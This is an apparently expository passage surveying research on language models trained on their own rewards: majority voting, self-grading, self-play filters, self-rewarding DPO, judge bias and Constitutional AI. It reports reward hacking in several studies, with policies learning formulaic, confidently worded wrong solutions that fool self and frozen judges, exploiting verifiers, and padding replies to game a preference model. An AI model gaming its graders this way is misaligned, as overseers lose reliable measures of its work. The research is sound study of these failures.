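They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own votes for 128 problems from MATH500, this time with full written solutions. They used the answer key to choose problems so that about half of the initial majorities were wrong. Each vote had eight samples, and training lasted 200 steps.

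A bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 should prevent collapse when added before the division but not when added after it. Among the problems without a dominant answer at the start, 66 to 79 percent collapsed onto one answer with no bonus, 62 to 77 percent with the bonus added after the division, and at most 2 percent in any of the six runs with the bonus added before it. Hwang and Hwang varied the coefficient and found that the threshold for preventing collapse was between 0.45 and 0.6 when the bonus was added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 when it was added after, consistent with the predictions of 0.51 and 1.38.

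The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| Measure | Before voting | Votes alone | Votes with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer among 32 samples (pass@32) | 81.6% | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A single sample is right (pass@1) | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| The majority of 32 samples is right | 53.7% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| A separate reward model picks a right answer from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

Compared with votes alone, the bonus raised pass@32 by 15 points but lowered pass@1 by 12, erasing nearly all of the improvement in pass@1. The model did best before any voting on every measure except pass@1, so a developer with a good way to choose among 32 samples would have done better on these problems without the training.

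That conclusion may not hold for easier problem sets. Half of the majority answers were wrong here, so votes could do little to help, and they did not raise majority accuracy as they have in other studies. Raising the bonus coefficient to 0.8 did not help either, as one of three runs almost stopped giving final answers and pass@1 fell to 24.3 percent in the other two.

### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

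Hwang and Hwang also proved that exploration can't change which of two answers is more likely if the training rule treats all answers alike. Suppose the answer 108 starts out more likely than 12. For 12 to overtake it, the two would first have to become equally likely. But a rule that treats them alike would then change their probabilities identically, so they would stay equal forever. The same reasoning works backward in time, so they would also have been equal at the start, which contradicts the assumption that 108 was more likely.

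The proof concerns the average update on one question, so sampling noise and parameters shared between questions can still reverse the order. In the MATH500 runs, 14.7 percent of the wrong majorities became right with the bonus, compared with 9.9 percent without it. But the runs with the bonus also lost more of the right majorities, 16.6 percent compared with 14.7 percent. Both differences could be due to chance.

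A reliable correction needs a signal that treats 12 and 108 differently. A small calculation shows how much of it a single question needs. Suppose the model gives 108 with probability $p$ and 12 otherwise. An answer key supplies the reward in a share $q$ of the updates, and agreement supplies it in the rest. The average reward is $(1-q)p$ for 108 and $(1-q)(1-p)+q$ for 12, so 12 gains when

$$q>1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

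If 108 has 60 percent of the probability, the key has to determine 17 percent of the updates. At 90 percent it has to determine 44 percent, and near total collapse it has to determine half. If majority votes over many samples replace the agreement reward, the key has to determine more than half of the updates at any stage, because 108 then gets the full reward however small its lead.

Waiting also slows the correction. The average update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 24 times smaller when 108 has 99 percent probability than when it has 60 percent. Exploration can therefore make outside evidence more effective by keeping the wrong answer's lead small until the evidence arrives.

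### Known answers for a few prompts

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how much evidence a model needs when it grades its own solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. After each solution, they showed the same model the problem, the solution and the final answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the log of the probability the model gave to "Yes".

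Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, close to the result of training with the answer key. When training continued well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model began writing formulaic solutions that declared the answer the only logical conclusion or repeated it many times, and the judge accepted them even when they were wrong.

Adding more judges did not prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the current model and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. As in Zhou's experiment, the policy learned to write wrong solutions that most judges accepted, including frozen ones.

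When the grading prompt included the correct number for 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly. Each batch had 96 prompts, so 1 percent is about one known answer per update.

The model can't influence the number in the grading prompt or which problems get one. It still gives the verdict, and could in principle accept a wrong answer even though the prompt contains the right one. A program that compares the two numbers would remove that risk, but Rentschler and Roberts left the comparison to the model.

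One percent is far less than the shares in the calculation above, probably because the two cases involve different errors. Persuasive writing is a habit the model can use on every problem, so a penalty on a few problems weakens it on all of them. A mistaken belief that 48 − 12 × 3 is 108 may affect only a few questions, and known answers to unrelated problems may do nothing to correct it. The experiment shows that a little evidence can stop a shared bad habit from spreading, but not that the same amount would correct individual mistakes.

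Using the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes" as the reward may also help. If persuasive text raises that probability for wrong answers from 97 to 99 percent, the reward rises by 0.02. If the judge has the right number and the probability falls to 1 percent, the reward drops by 4.6. When this happens on 1 percent of the problems, it lowers the average reward by 0.046, more than twice the gain.

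Rentschler and Roberts suggest instead that the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting. That is possible, but the update trains the model only on its solutions, so any effect on the judge would have to come through the shared weights. Their result also comes from one small model and school mathematics, where the known answer is a single number.

### Filtering questions that the model writes itself

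In *self-play*, a model writes its own problems as well as solving them. The loop then has another way to fail, because the problems themselves can be bad. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared two remedies, filtering the problems and basing the reward on the truth. One round works like this:

1. Qwen3-4B-Base, acting as the *proposer*, writes a short Python program and an input for it.
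2. A filter, which they call a *gate*, runs the program twice. It keeps the task only if the program works and prints the same output both times.
3. The same model, acting as the *solver*, predicts the output 16 times.
4. Each prediction earns a reward. In some runs, the reward is 1 if the prediction matches the real output and 0 otherwise. In others, it is the share of the 16 predictions that agree with it.

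The proposer earns more when the solver fails. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. These are the solver's accuracies:

| Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Real output | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
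| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the gate off and a reward for agreement, the Python solver reached almost complete agreement within about 200 steps, and nearly all of its predictions were wrong. More surprisingly, training without the gate also failed when the reward was based on the real output, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time. The recorded output is then partly random, so the solver can't learn to predict it.

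The need for a strict gate depends on whether a task can have an ambiguous answer. Pu and colleagues conclude more broadly that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. But in the toy language, solvers rewarded for the real output did not collapse without the gate, although they hardly improved.

The runs on contest mathematics also conflict with the claim that a gate is enough. The gate is meant to ensure that problems have definite answers, and contest problems already do, yet training on votes still ended in collapse. Pu and colleagues' runs were much smaller, with at most 5,600 tasks (700 steps of eight tasks), while He and colleagues' most stable run used about 64,000 problems before it collapsed. When both roles used self-generated rewards, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's new tasks entered the training set late in training, so the solver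 was mostly repeating old ones. Vote-trained models also stayed stable on small, repeated sets of problems. The gate removes one cause of collapse, but Pu and colleagues' runs were probably too small to reveal others.

The model can influence which valid programs it writes, but not whether a given program runs and repeats its output. With agreement as the reward, the model also decides which output counts as right. The gate makes it likely that each task has one right answer, but doesn't provide the solver with that answer. The gate is also imperfect, since a program that behaves randomly only once in a hundred runs will usually pass.

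Using the real output to reward the proposer did not help a solver that learned from agreement. In Python without the gate, that solver collapsed even faster than when the proposer relied on its own claims about the output. Pu and colleagues suggest that a better-informed proposer writes cleaner tasks, which makes it easier for the solver to reach agreement. But the effect may not be general, because in the toy language the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 38 percent, compared with 18 percent for the other run.

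They also tested gates that let some failed programs through, using agreement as the solver's reward. Test accuracy fell from 67.4 percent to 66.8 percent when the gate admitted 5 percent of failed programs, to 65.1 percent at 20 percent, and to 0.4 percent at 40 percent. A broader set of tests did not reveal this drop, since its average was 32.9 percent, slightly above its starting level. The gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks gave a much earlier warning, growing from 0.16 to 0.44 when the gate admitted only 5 percent of failed programs.

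Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 percent of the failed programs. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent with a strict gate throughout. Some of this difference may be chance, since admitting 5 percent from the start had done little harm.

### Rewarding new questions

A gate can check that a problem is valid, but not whether the solver can still learn from it. *OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-play collapse in which the proposer keeps generating familiar problems. Performance rises for a few rounds and then falls. To prevent this, the method trains a detector on problems from earlier rounds and reduces the proposer's reward when a new problem resembles them too closely. In experiments on mathematics and code, this prevented the collapse and let the models improve for many more rounds.

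The model can't change the record of past problems, but it has some influence over how the detector compares them with new ones, because the detector uses the solver's internal representations. If training changes these, two problems that once had similar representations may later have different ones.

Comparing new problems with all earlier ones is sensible. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposer can cycle through the same types of problem from round to round when a method enforces variety only within each batch. Rewording can also hide the repetition, and the rewards may not reveal it. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards rose over nine rounds, and warns that tasks can become unstable or degenerate even as rewards rise.

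A novelty reward encourages new questions and the bonus for rare answers encourages new answers, but neither provides evidence about which answer is right. For example, a solver that works from left to right can repeat that mistake on a new problem such as "What is 50 − 10 × 4?" If the reward depends on a vote among its own answers, it may be rewarded for the mistake.

### Checking an answer by calculation

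Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In the number game Countdown, players combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 23, they could answer 3 × 5 + 8. There are 192 ways to arrange three numbers, two operations and a pair of brackets, but checking a proposed solution takes only two calculations. Checking an answer to "What is 48 − 12 × 3?" is about as hard as solving it, because the obvious way to check is to work it out again.

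He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown problems. Each model proposed a solution, then verified it in response to a second prompt, and its verdict became the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy than copies rewarded for the average log-probability of their responses. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the policy began to exploit the verifier. They then recovered, and true accuracy rose throughout.

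He et al. class this as an external reward and argue that such rewards stay reliable as the model improves. That is true when a program does the arithmetic. In their experiment, the model can't change the target or the rules of arithmetic, but it can influence the verdict because it acts as the judge. Reward accuracy settled only somewhat above 50 percent, so the model still made many mistakes in judging.

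The result also depended on the wording of the verification prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its score rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80. Self-verification can help a model choose better answers, but only if the model can carry out the check. For Countdown, a short program could check the answers instead, and its standard would not change during training.

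Most requests to a language model have no such program. He and colleagues point to existing text as another source of rewards. A model can reason about what comes next in a document and earn a reward when it predicts the actual next words. Its own opinions can't change those words, and the supply of text is very large. But the reward measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, and the writer may have been wrong.

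## What happens when a model grades its own open-ended answers?

When a language model trains on its own grades for essays, advice and explanations, outside judges usually rate its answers higher after the first round or two. Later rounds add less, and in some experiments they undo the gains. The size of the real improvement is uncertain, because there is no answer key and the outside judge is usually another language model, which may share the trained model's bias toward long, polished text.

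### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues introduced this form of self-rewarding with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They began by fine-tuning it on two sets of seed data:

- 3,200 prompts with highly ranked answers, all written by people, taught the model to answer.
- 1,630 graded answers taught it to grade. A version of the model trained only on the first set wrote the grades and short justifications, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers as people had.

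Two self-rewarded rounds followed the seed training, which Yuan and colleagues count as the first of three iterations. In each self-rewarded round, a fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training answered them, graded its own answers, and learned by DPO from pairs of the best- and worst-graded ones. The second self-rewarded round used 6,942 pairs, about 75 percent more than the first.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
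|---|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarded round | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two self-rewarded rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

Most of the model's skill at grading came from the seed data. Before it saw any graded examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1 percent of pairs. The graded examples added 13.6 points. The two self-rewarded rounds added another 3.0, some of which may be chance, since the test set had only 541 examples. Those rounds included no training on grades, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model got better at grading because it got better at following instructions. The wording of the grading prompt mattered far more, as replacing the additive prompt with a multiple-choice one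 lowered the initial 65.1 percent to 26.6.

The win rate doubled, but scores on several tests with answer keys fell slightly. Accuracy went from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on GSM8K, from 57.5 to 53.1 on a school science test and from 35.5 to 31.9 on a test of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues consider these scores roughly unchanged and point out that the training prompts were mostly unrelated to these tests. They suggest that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

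### Longer answers and a third-round decline

Judges tend to favor longer answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a *length-controlled* win rate, which adjusts for length. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised the plain win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 16.1 to 28.4 percent, while its answers almost doubled in length. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5 to 26.7 percent in the first round, then fell to 24.0.

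Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested a method called DICE, which needs no written grades. It scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability, which is the reward that DPO implicitly fits. A model that has been through DPO on preference data from elsewhere can therefore already score its own answers. These scores strongly favored longer answers. Winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones until Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty for each character. When Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on its own pairs, one round raised its length-controlled win rate from 12.7 to 18.9 percent with the penalty, but only to 13.3 percent without it. Doubling the penalty made the answers too short and gave a win rate of 14.4 percent.

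Even with the penalty, DICE got worse in its third round, and so did a baseline that used written grades. The next table gives length-controlled win rates in percent and includes four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding from *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Experiment | Grader | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
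| Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues | DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues | Written grades | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 | – |
| Zephyr 7B, Chen and colleagues | DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 | – |
| Zephyr 7B, Chen and colleagues | Written grades | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Zhou and colleagues | Written grades | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | – |
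| Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues | Written grades | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |

The judges and starting models differ, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

Chen and colleagues suggest that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline, but they did not test this. The other rows give the idea mixed support. Wang and colleagues used fresh prompts in each round, and their model kept improving. Zhou and colleagues drew a new random sample of prompts each round, but their model declined after the first.

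Reusing prompts was less of a problem with majority voting, perhaps because a vote provides no signal once all the answers agree. A method that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest can train on any difference in score, so it keeps training even as the differences shrink.

### Why the learning signal fades

For one pair of answers, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

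where $\hat r$ measures how much more the policy favors the winner $y_w$ over the loser $y_l$ than the reference policy does. At the start of a round the two policies are identical, so $\hat r=0$ and the factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ is one half. It is the bracket that shrinks from round to round.

Suppose a simplified policy sets an answer's log-probability by adding up weighted features, such as completeness and clarity. The bracket is the difference between the two answers' features. If both answers are equally complete and their clarity is 0.9 and 0.2, the difference is 0.7. If training has raised the weaker answer's clarity to 0.8, the difference is 0.1 and the gradient is one-seventh as large.

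Wang and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the length of the bracket is at most

$$C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

$h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers. The number $C$ can differ from pair to pair, so the gradient is certain to vanish only if $C$ doesn't grow as the representations converge. Their measurements still fit the account. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, the gap between the scores that GPT-4o-mini gave to chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the representations became more alike.

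A weak signal would only slow learning if the grades were accurate, but grading errors make it harmful. Suppose the model's grades have random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The model then ranks a pair correctly 90 percent of the time if the better answer is really 0.9 points better, but only 56 percent of the time if it is 0.1 points better. DPO still treats a near tie as a clear win.

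### Taking the losing answers from an old model

Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the two answers apart by taking them from different stages of training. One round works like this:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the winner. The lowest-graded answer from either model becomes the loser.
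3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model grades one of these above the winner, it becomes the new winner.
5. DPO trains the current model on the revised pairs, and the researchers discard the future model.

Each round of this method requires two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.44 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 with this method and 19.69 percent with ordinary self-rewarding. The length-controlled win rates were 27.9 and 19.9 percent.

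The old answers probably contribute most of the gain. Without the future model, four rounds gave a plain win rate of 29.06 percent, although the length-controlled rate was two points lower than with the full method. The benefit varied by model. On Llama 70B, the plain win rate rose only from 32.9 to 33.7 percent. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, it rose from 3.4 to 8.2 percent, but the length-controlled rate stayed at 3.4, so longer answers probably explain that gain. Answers from an untrained model tend to be shorter, and using them as the losing answers may teach the current model to write longer ones.

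Gains are smaller on tests with answer keys. Accuracy on GSM8K was 53.0 percent before training, 55.0 after ordinary self-rewarding and 56.3 after the temporal version.

The method widens the contrast between answers without making the grader more accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both methods improved markedly. A 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as self-grading.

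### Does agreement between internal judges make them more accurate?

Another approach is to train less on grades that look unreliable. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argue that bias builds up because self-rewarding forces a choice between answers of similar quality. CREAM ranks each set of answers twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round. It then trains on both possible orders of each pair:

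$$\mathcal L=C\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l\succ y_w)$$

The weight $C$ is higher when the two rankings agree more. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\hat r)=C$. With $\beta=1$ and $C=0.8$, training stops raising the winner's odds against the loser once they reach four times their value under the reference model. With $C=0.5$, the odds stay at their reference value. Ordinary DPO corresponds to $C=1$, which sets no limit on the odds.

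This limits the damage from uncertain grades but, like a slow teacher, doesn't limit the damage from mistakes that both versions of the model make. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) concentrated training on prompts where self-grades were least reliable. Under this training, CREAM collapsed as ordinary self-rewarding did.

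Zhou and colleagues compared two judges within the same model, one that writes its verdicts and one that uses DICE's probability ratio. During ordinary self-rewarding, the two disagreed on 48 to 52 percent of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Their remedy, SCIR, moves each judge's prediction toward the other's, with a stop-gradient on the target, and rewards confident predictions. It then runs DPO only on pairs where the judges agree. To discourage agreement based on a shared shortcut, such as always choosing the first answer, SCIR varies the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt.

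After three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8 to 24.9 percent. Ordinary self-rewarding ended at 10.7 percent, and training with a separate reward model ended at 15.9 percent.

Agreement between two judges is more informative when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each judge is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 52 percent of pairs, and 69 percent of those shared verdicts are right. If one judge copies the other, they agree on every pair but are still right only 60 percent of the time. Training judges to agree can therefore make their agreement less informative, unless the training also corrects their mistakes.

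Zhou and colleagues looked for such corrections with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Under ordinary self-rewarding, the judge that writes its verdicts was right on only about 50 percent of pairs for Mistral-7B and 60 percent for the Instruct version. When both judges agreed, their verdicts were more accurate than those of either judge alone. For the Instruct version, the accuracy of these shared verdicts rose over the rounds with SCIR and fell without it, which suggests that SCIR improved accuracy as well as consistency. The comparison is imperfect because each method was scored only on pairs where it gave a usable verdict, and some methods may have skipped more of the hard pairs.

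### How accurate does the grader have to be?

Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing some of the model's grades. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions and used GPT-5 as the outside judge. The model's grades for its own answers initially matched GPT-5's 84.8 percent of the time. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised answer quality, as scored by GPT-5, from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. When the researchers flipped enough correct grades to lower the initial agreement to 80.6 percent, quality rose by only 0.3 points. With initial agreement at 72.1 percent, quality fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0 percent, it fell to 11.6 percent.

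The threshold depends on the model and the task. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent with its own unaltered grades, which matched GPT-5's 71.8 percent of the time.

A control with a frozen judge shows how much of the harm comes from changes in the judge. Both versions received the same first update, based on grades that matched GPT-5's 72.1 percent of the time. By the third round, quality had fallen another 12.8 points when the current model did the grading, but only 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. This is much stronger evidence that shared weights cause damage than the earlier comparison by Stranges and Yang, in which freezing the judge made no clear difference.

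Another intervention supports the same explanation. Zhu and colleagues estimated which parts of each update would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and halved those parts. The 3-billion-parameter model then finished at 84.4 percent instead of 45.4 percent. That was still below its starting point, so self-rewarding was not useful for this model even with this change.

### A toy experiment with known quality

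Researchers can't measure true quality exactly in real open-ended tasks. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a toy setting where they can. The only possible outputs are the 4,096 sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, and a fixed formula gives each sequence a true quality. One small network acts as the policy, and a separate one acts as the judge. The judge was trained beforehand to partly match the formula, but the formula itself is hidden from it.

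Because the outputs are so few, Sarr could calculate three quantities exactly:

- *True quality* is the average value of the policy's outputs under the hidden formula.
- *Judge quality* is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the formula over all 4,096 sequences.
- *Internal score* is the average score that the judge gives to the policy's outputs.

When the policy and judge trained together, true quality rose in the first iteration and then barely improved. Judge quality fell, and by the third iteration the policy produced nearly the same output every time. The internal score kept rising, as it did in the mathematics runs that collapsed.

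| Condition | True quality at the end | Judge quality at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge train together | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, with some corrections from the formula | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Several judges, averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge continually corrected by the formula | 2.214 | 0.993 |

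Freezing the judge preserved its quality but hardly helped the policy. The correlation covers all possible outputs, but the policy moves toward the few that the judge rates highest, and the judge can be wrong about those even if it ranks the rest well. Slower updates helped more, which fits the results with slow teachers in mathematics.

The small differences in the table may not mean much, since the baseline had five runs and Sarr reports the best of several settings for most remedies. Sarr also counts the version with some corrections as practical, but those corrections use true quality, which a developer grading essays would not know. Sarr's toy setup has no language or prompts, and its policy and judge don't share weights. Shared weights caused the damage in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which may be why freezing the judge helped so much less here.

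### Who checks the outside judge?

The usual benchmarks for open-ended answers report how often another language model prefers the answers, so they don't measure true quality either. That judge can also influence the training. Temporal Self-Rewarding used GPT-4o to grade the examples its models learned to grade from, and again as the judge on all three of its main benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues had Claude 2 compare successive versions of their model to decide when to stop training. Chen and colleagues chose some of their settings by AlpacaEval scores, although the ones that worked best there also did best on a second benchmark with a different judge.

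One known bias is *self-preference*, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and another model's answers an average of 7. If the trusted scores for its own answers average 7.8, its bias is only 0.2 points, and most of the one-point gap has another cause. Both pre-trained and post-trained models still showed some self-preference by this measure.

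Self-preference should matter less in an ordinary self-rewarding loop than in a benchmark, because the loop's candidates all come from the same model and an equal bonus for each leaves their order unchanged. It could matter more in Temporal Self-Rewarding, where the current model grades its own answers alongside those of its older version. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), judges may also prefer models similar to themselves, which can favor the trained model in a benchmark.

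Choosing a stronger or unrelated judge does not fully solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, with enough training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could learn patterns that misled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Zhou also tested judges from other developers in the 2026 mathematics experiment, where a model learned to write more convincing wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48 to 57 percent with a Llama judge and from 76 to 92 percent with a Gemma judge. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to approve an answer, 55 percent of the wrong ones passed. Essays have no answer key, so the same kind of error in an essay would look like an improvement.

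Human readers are a more independent check, but there is little evidence from them. Yuan and colleagues themselves compared their models' answers with a baseline's on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Later versions won more often, as they did when GPT-4 was the judge, but with 50 prompts the margin of error on a win rate can be as large as 14 points. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its judge came to agree better with people, which is evidence about the grading but not about the answers. Earlier work cited by Zhou also found that people sometimes prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. A more informative test would have readers from outside the research team compare answers of similar length from every round, and check the factual claims before choosing.

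## Does a written constitution keep self-critique on course?

A written constitution gives self-critique a human standard whose wording stays the same during training, and several experiments have used one to make models less harmful. But the model has to interpret that wording in every case, and its interpretation may change as it trains. Researchers have mostly measured how models behave after this training, and have rarely tested whether the models' interpretation of the constitution changes.

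### One request through both stages

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Unlike a model that grades its essays for general quality, their model judged answers against principles about avoiding harm. They started with a 52-billion-parameter model that had learned from human ratings to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

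1. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
2. The training program draws one of 16 principles at random and tells the model to identify what is harmful in its answer. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The program tells the model to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk.
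4. The program repeats the critique and the rewrite until there are four revisions, with a new random principle each time.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage turns the principles into a reward. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers the wifi request twice. Answer A declines and suggests asking the neighbor for the password, and answer B declines with an insult.

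1. A separate *feedback model* reads both answers and a random principle, for example to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.
2. The program records the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B", say 0.85 and 0.15.
3. A *preference model* learns to score answers from 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

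Paid raters found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison somewhat favors the constitutional model because Bai and colleagues told the raters to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless, while the human labels used to train the other models were collected earlier and had probably rewarded evasion.

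### What stays fixed and what can move

| Part | During the 2022 reinforcement learning run | If developers repeat the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the principles | Fixed | Fixed until people revise it |
| Human helpfulness comparisons | Fixed | Fixed, but they cover older answers |
| Reading of the principles | Recorded once, in the labels | Changes if a newly trained model writes the labels |
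| Preference model | Frozen | Retrained on the new labels |
| Policy | Changes at every update | Changes at every update |

The 2022 experiment was therefore not a closed loop. The feedback model's interpretation of the principles could not drift during the run, because it had made all its judgments before the run began. People also supplied much more than the constitution. They wrote 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the worked examples that showed the models how to critique and compare.

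The policy could still exploit the frozen preference model. With too much training, it became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues got better answers by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction.

They also limited the labels to between 40 and 60 percent, because the feedback model's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent when it reasoned before choosing. To fit a label of 99 percent, a preference model has to score the winner 4.6 points above the loser, since $\log(0.99/0.01)=4.6$. At 60 percent, the gap is only 0.4 points. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

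Even without training between steps, a model can apply a constitution inconsistently. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision condemns theft as unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this answer as perfect. The third is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final revision leaves out such talk. The program draws a new principle for each critique, which may explain some of these reversals but not the error in the third critique.

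Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique and revising directly made no noticeable difference. The number of principles did not seem to affect harmlessness either. Both results suggest that the revisions depended on a general concept of harm the model had already learned.

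### A small model and its bad revisions

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B, a model less than a sixth as large. Zhang replaced the preference model and reinforcement learning with DPO, and used GPT-4o to choose the better answer in each pair. So the small model wrote and revised its own answers but didn't judge them in the second stage.

| Measure | Before | After |
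|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness, first reply (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness, second reply (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |

Harmful requests succeeded about 40 percent less often, and average helpfulness fell by just under 10 percent. Most of the drop in helpfulness came from the second reply in each conversation.

The final model also collapsed visibly, ending some answers by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the model's revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had learned from its own bad text, so using an outside judge in the second stage did not prevent the collapse.

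Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The experiment can't establish that, because it tested only one model size and included no comparison run with clean revisions.

Zhang's follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, is a student project for a Stanford course. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis and cut-off endings from the revisions, and later from the answer pairs. It was instructed not to change whether an answer refused or complied. The training method was still DPO, so the design targets data quality, rather than the optimization method, as the cause of collapse.

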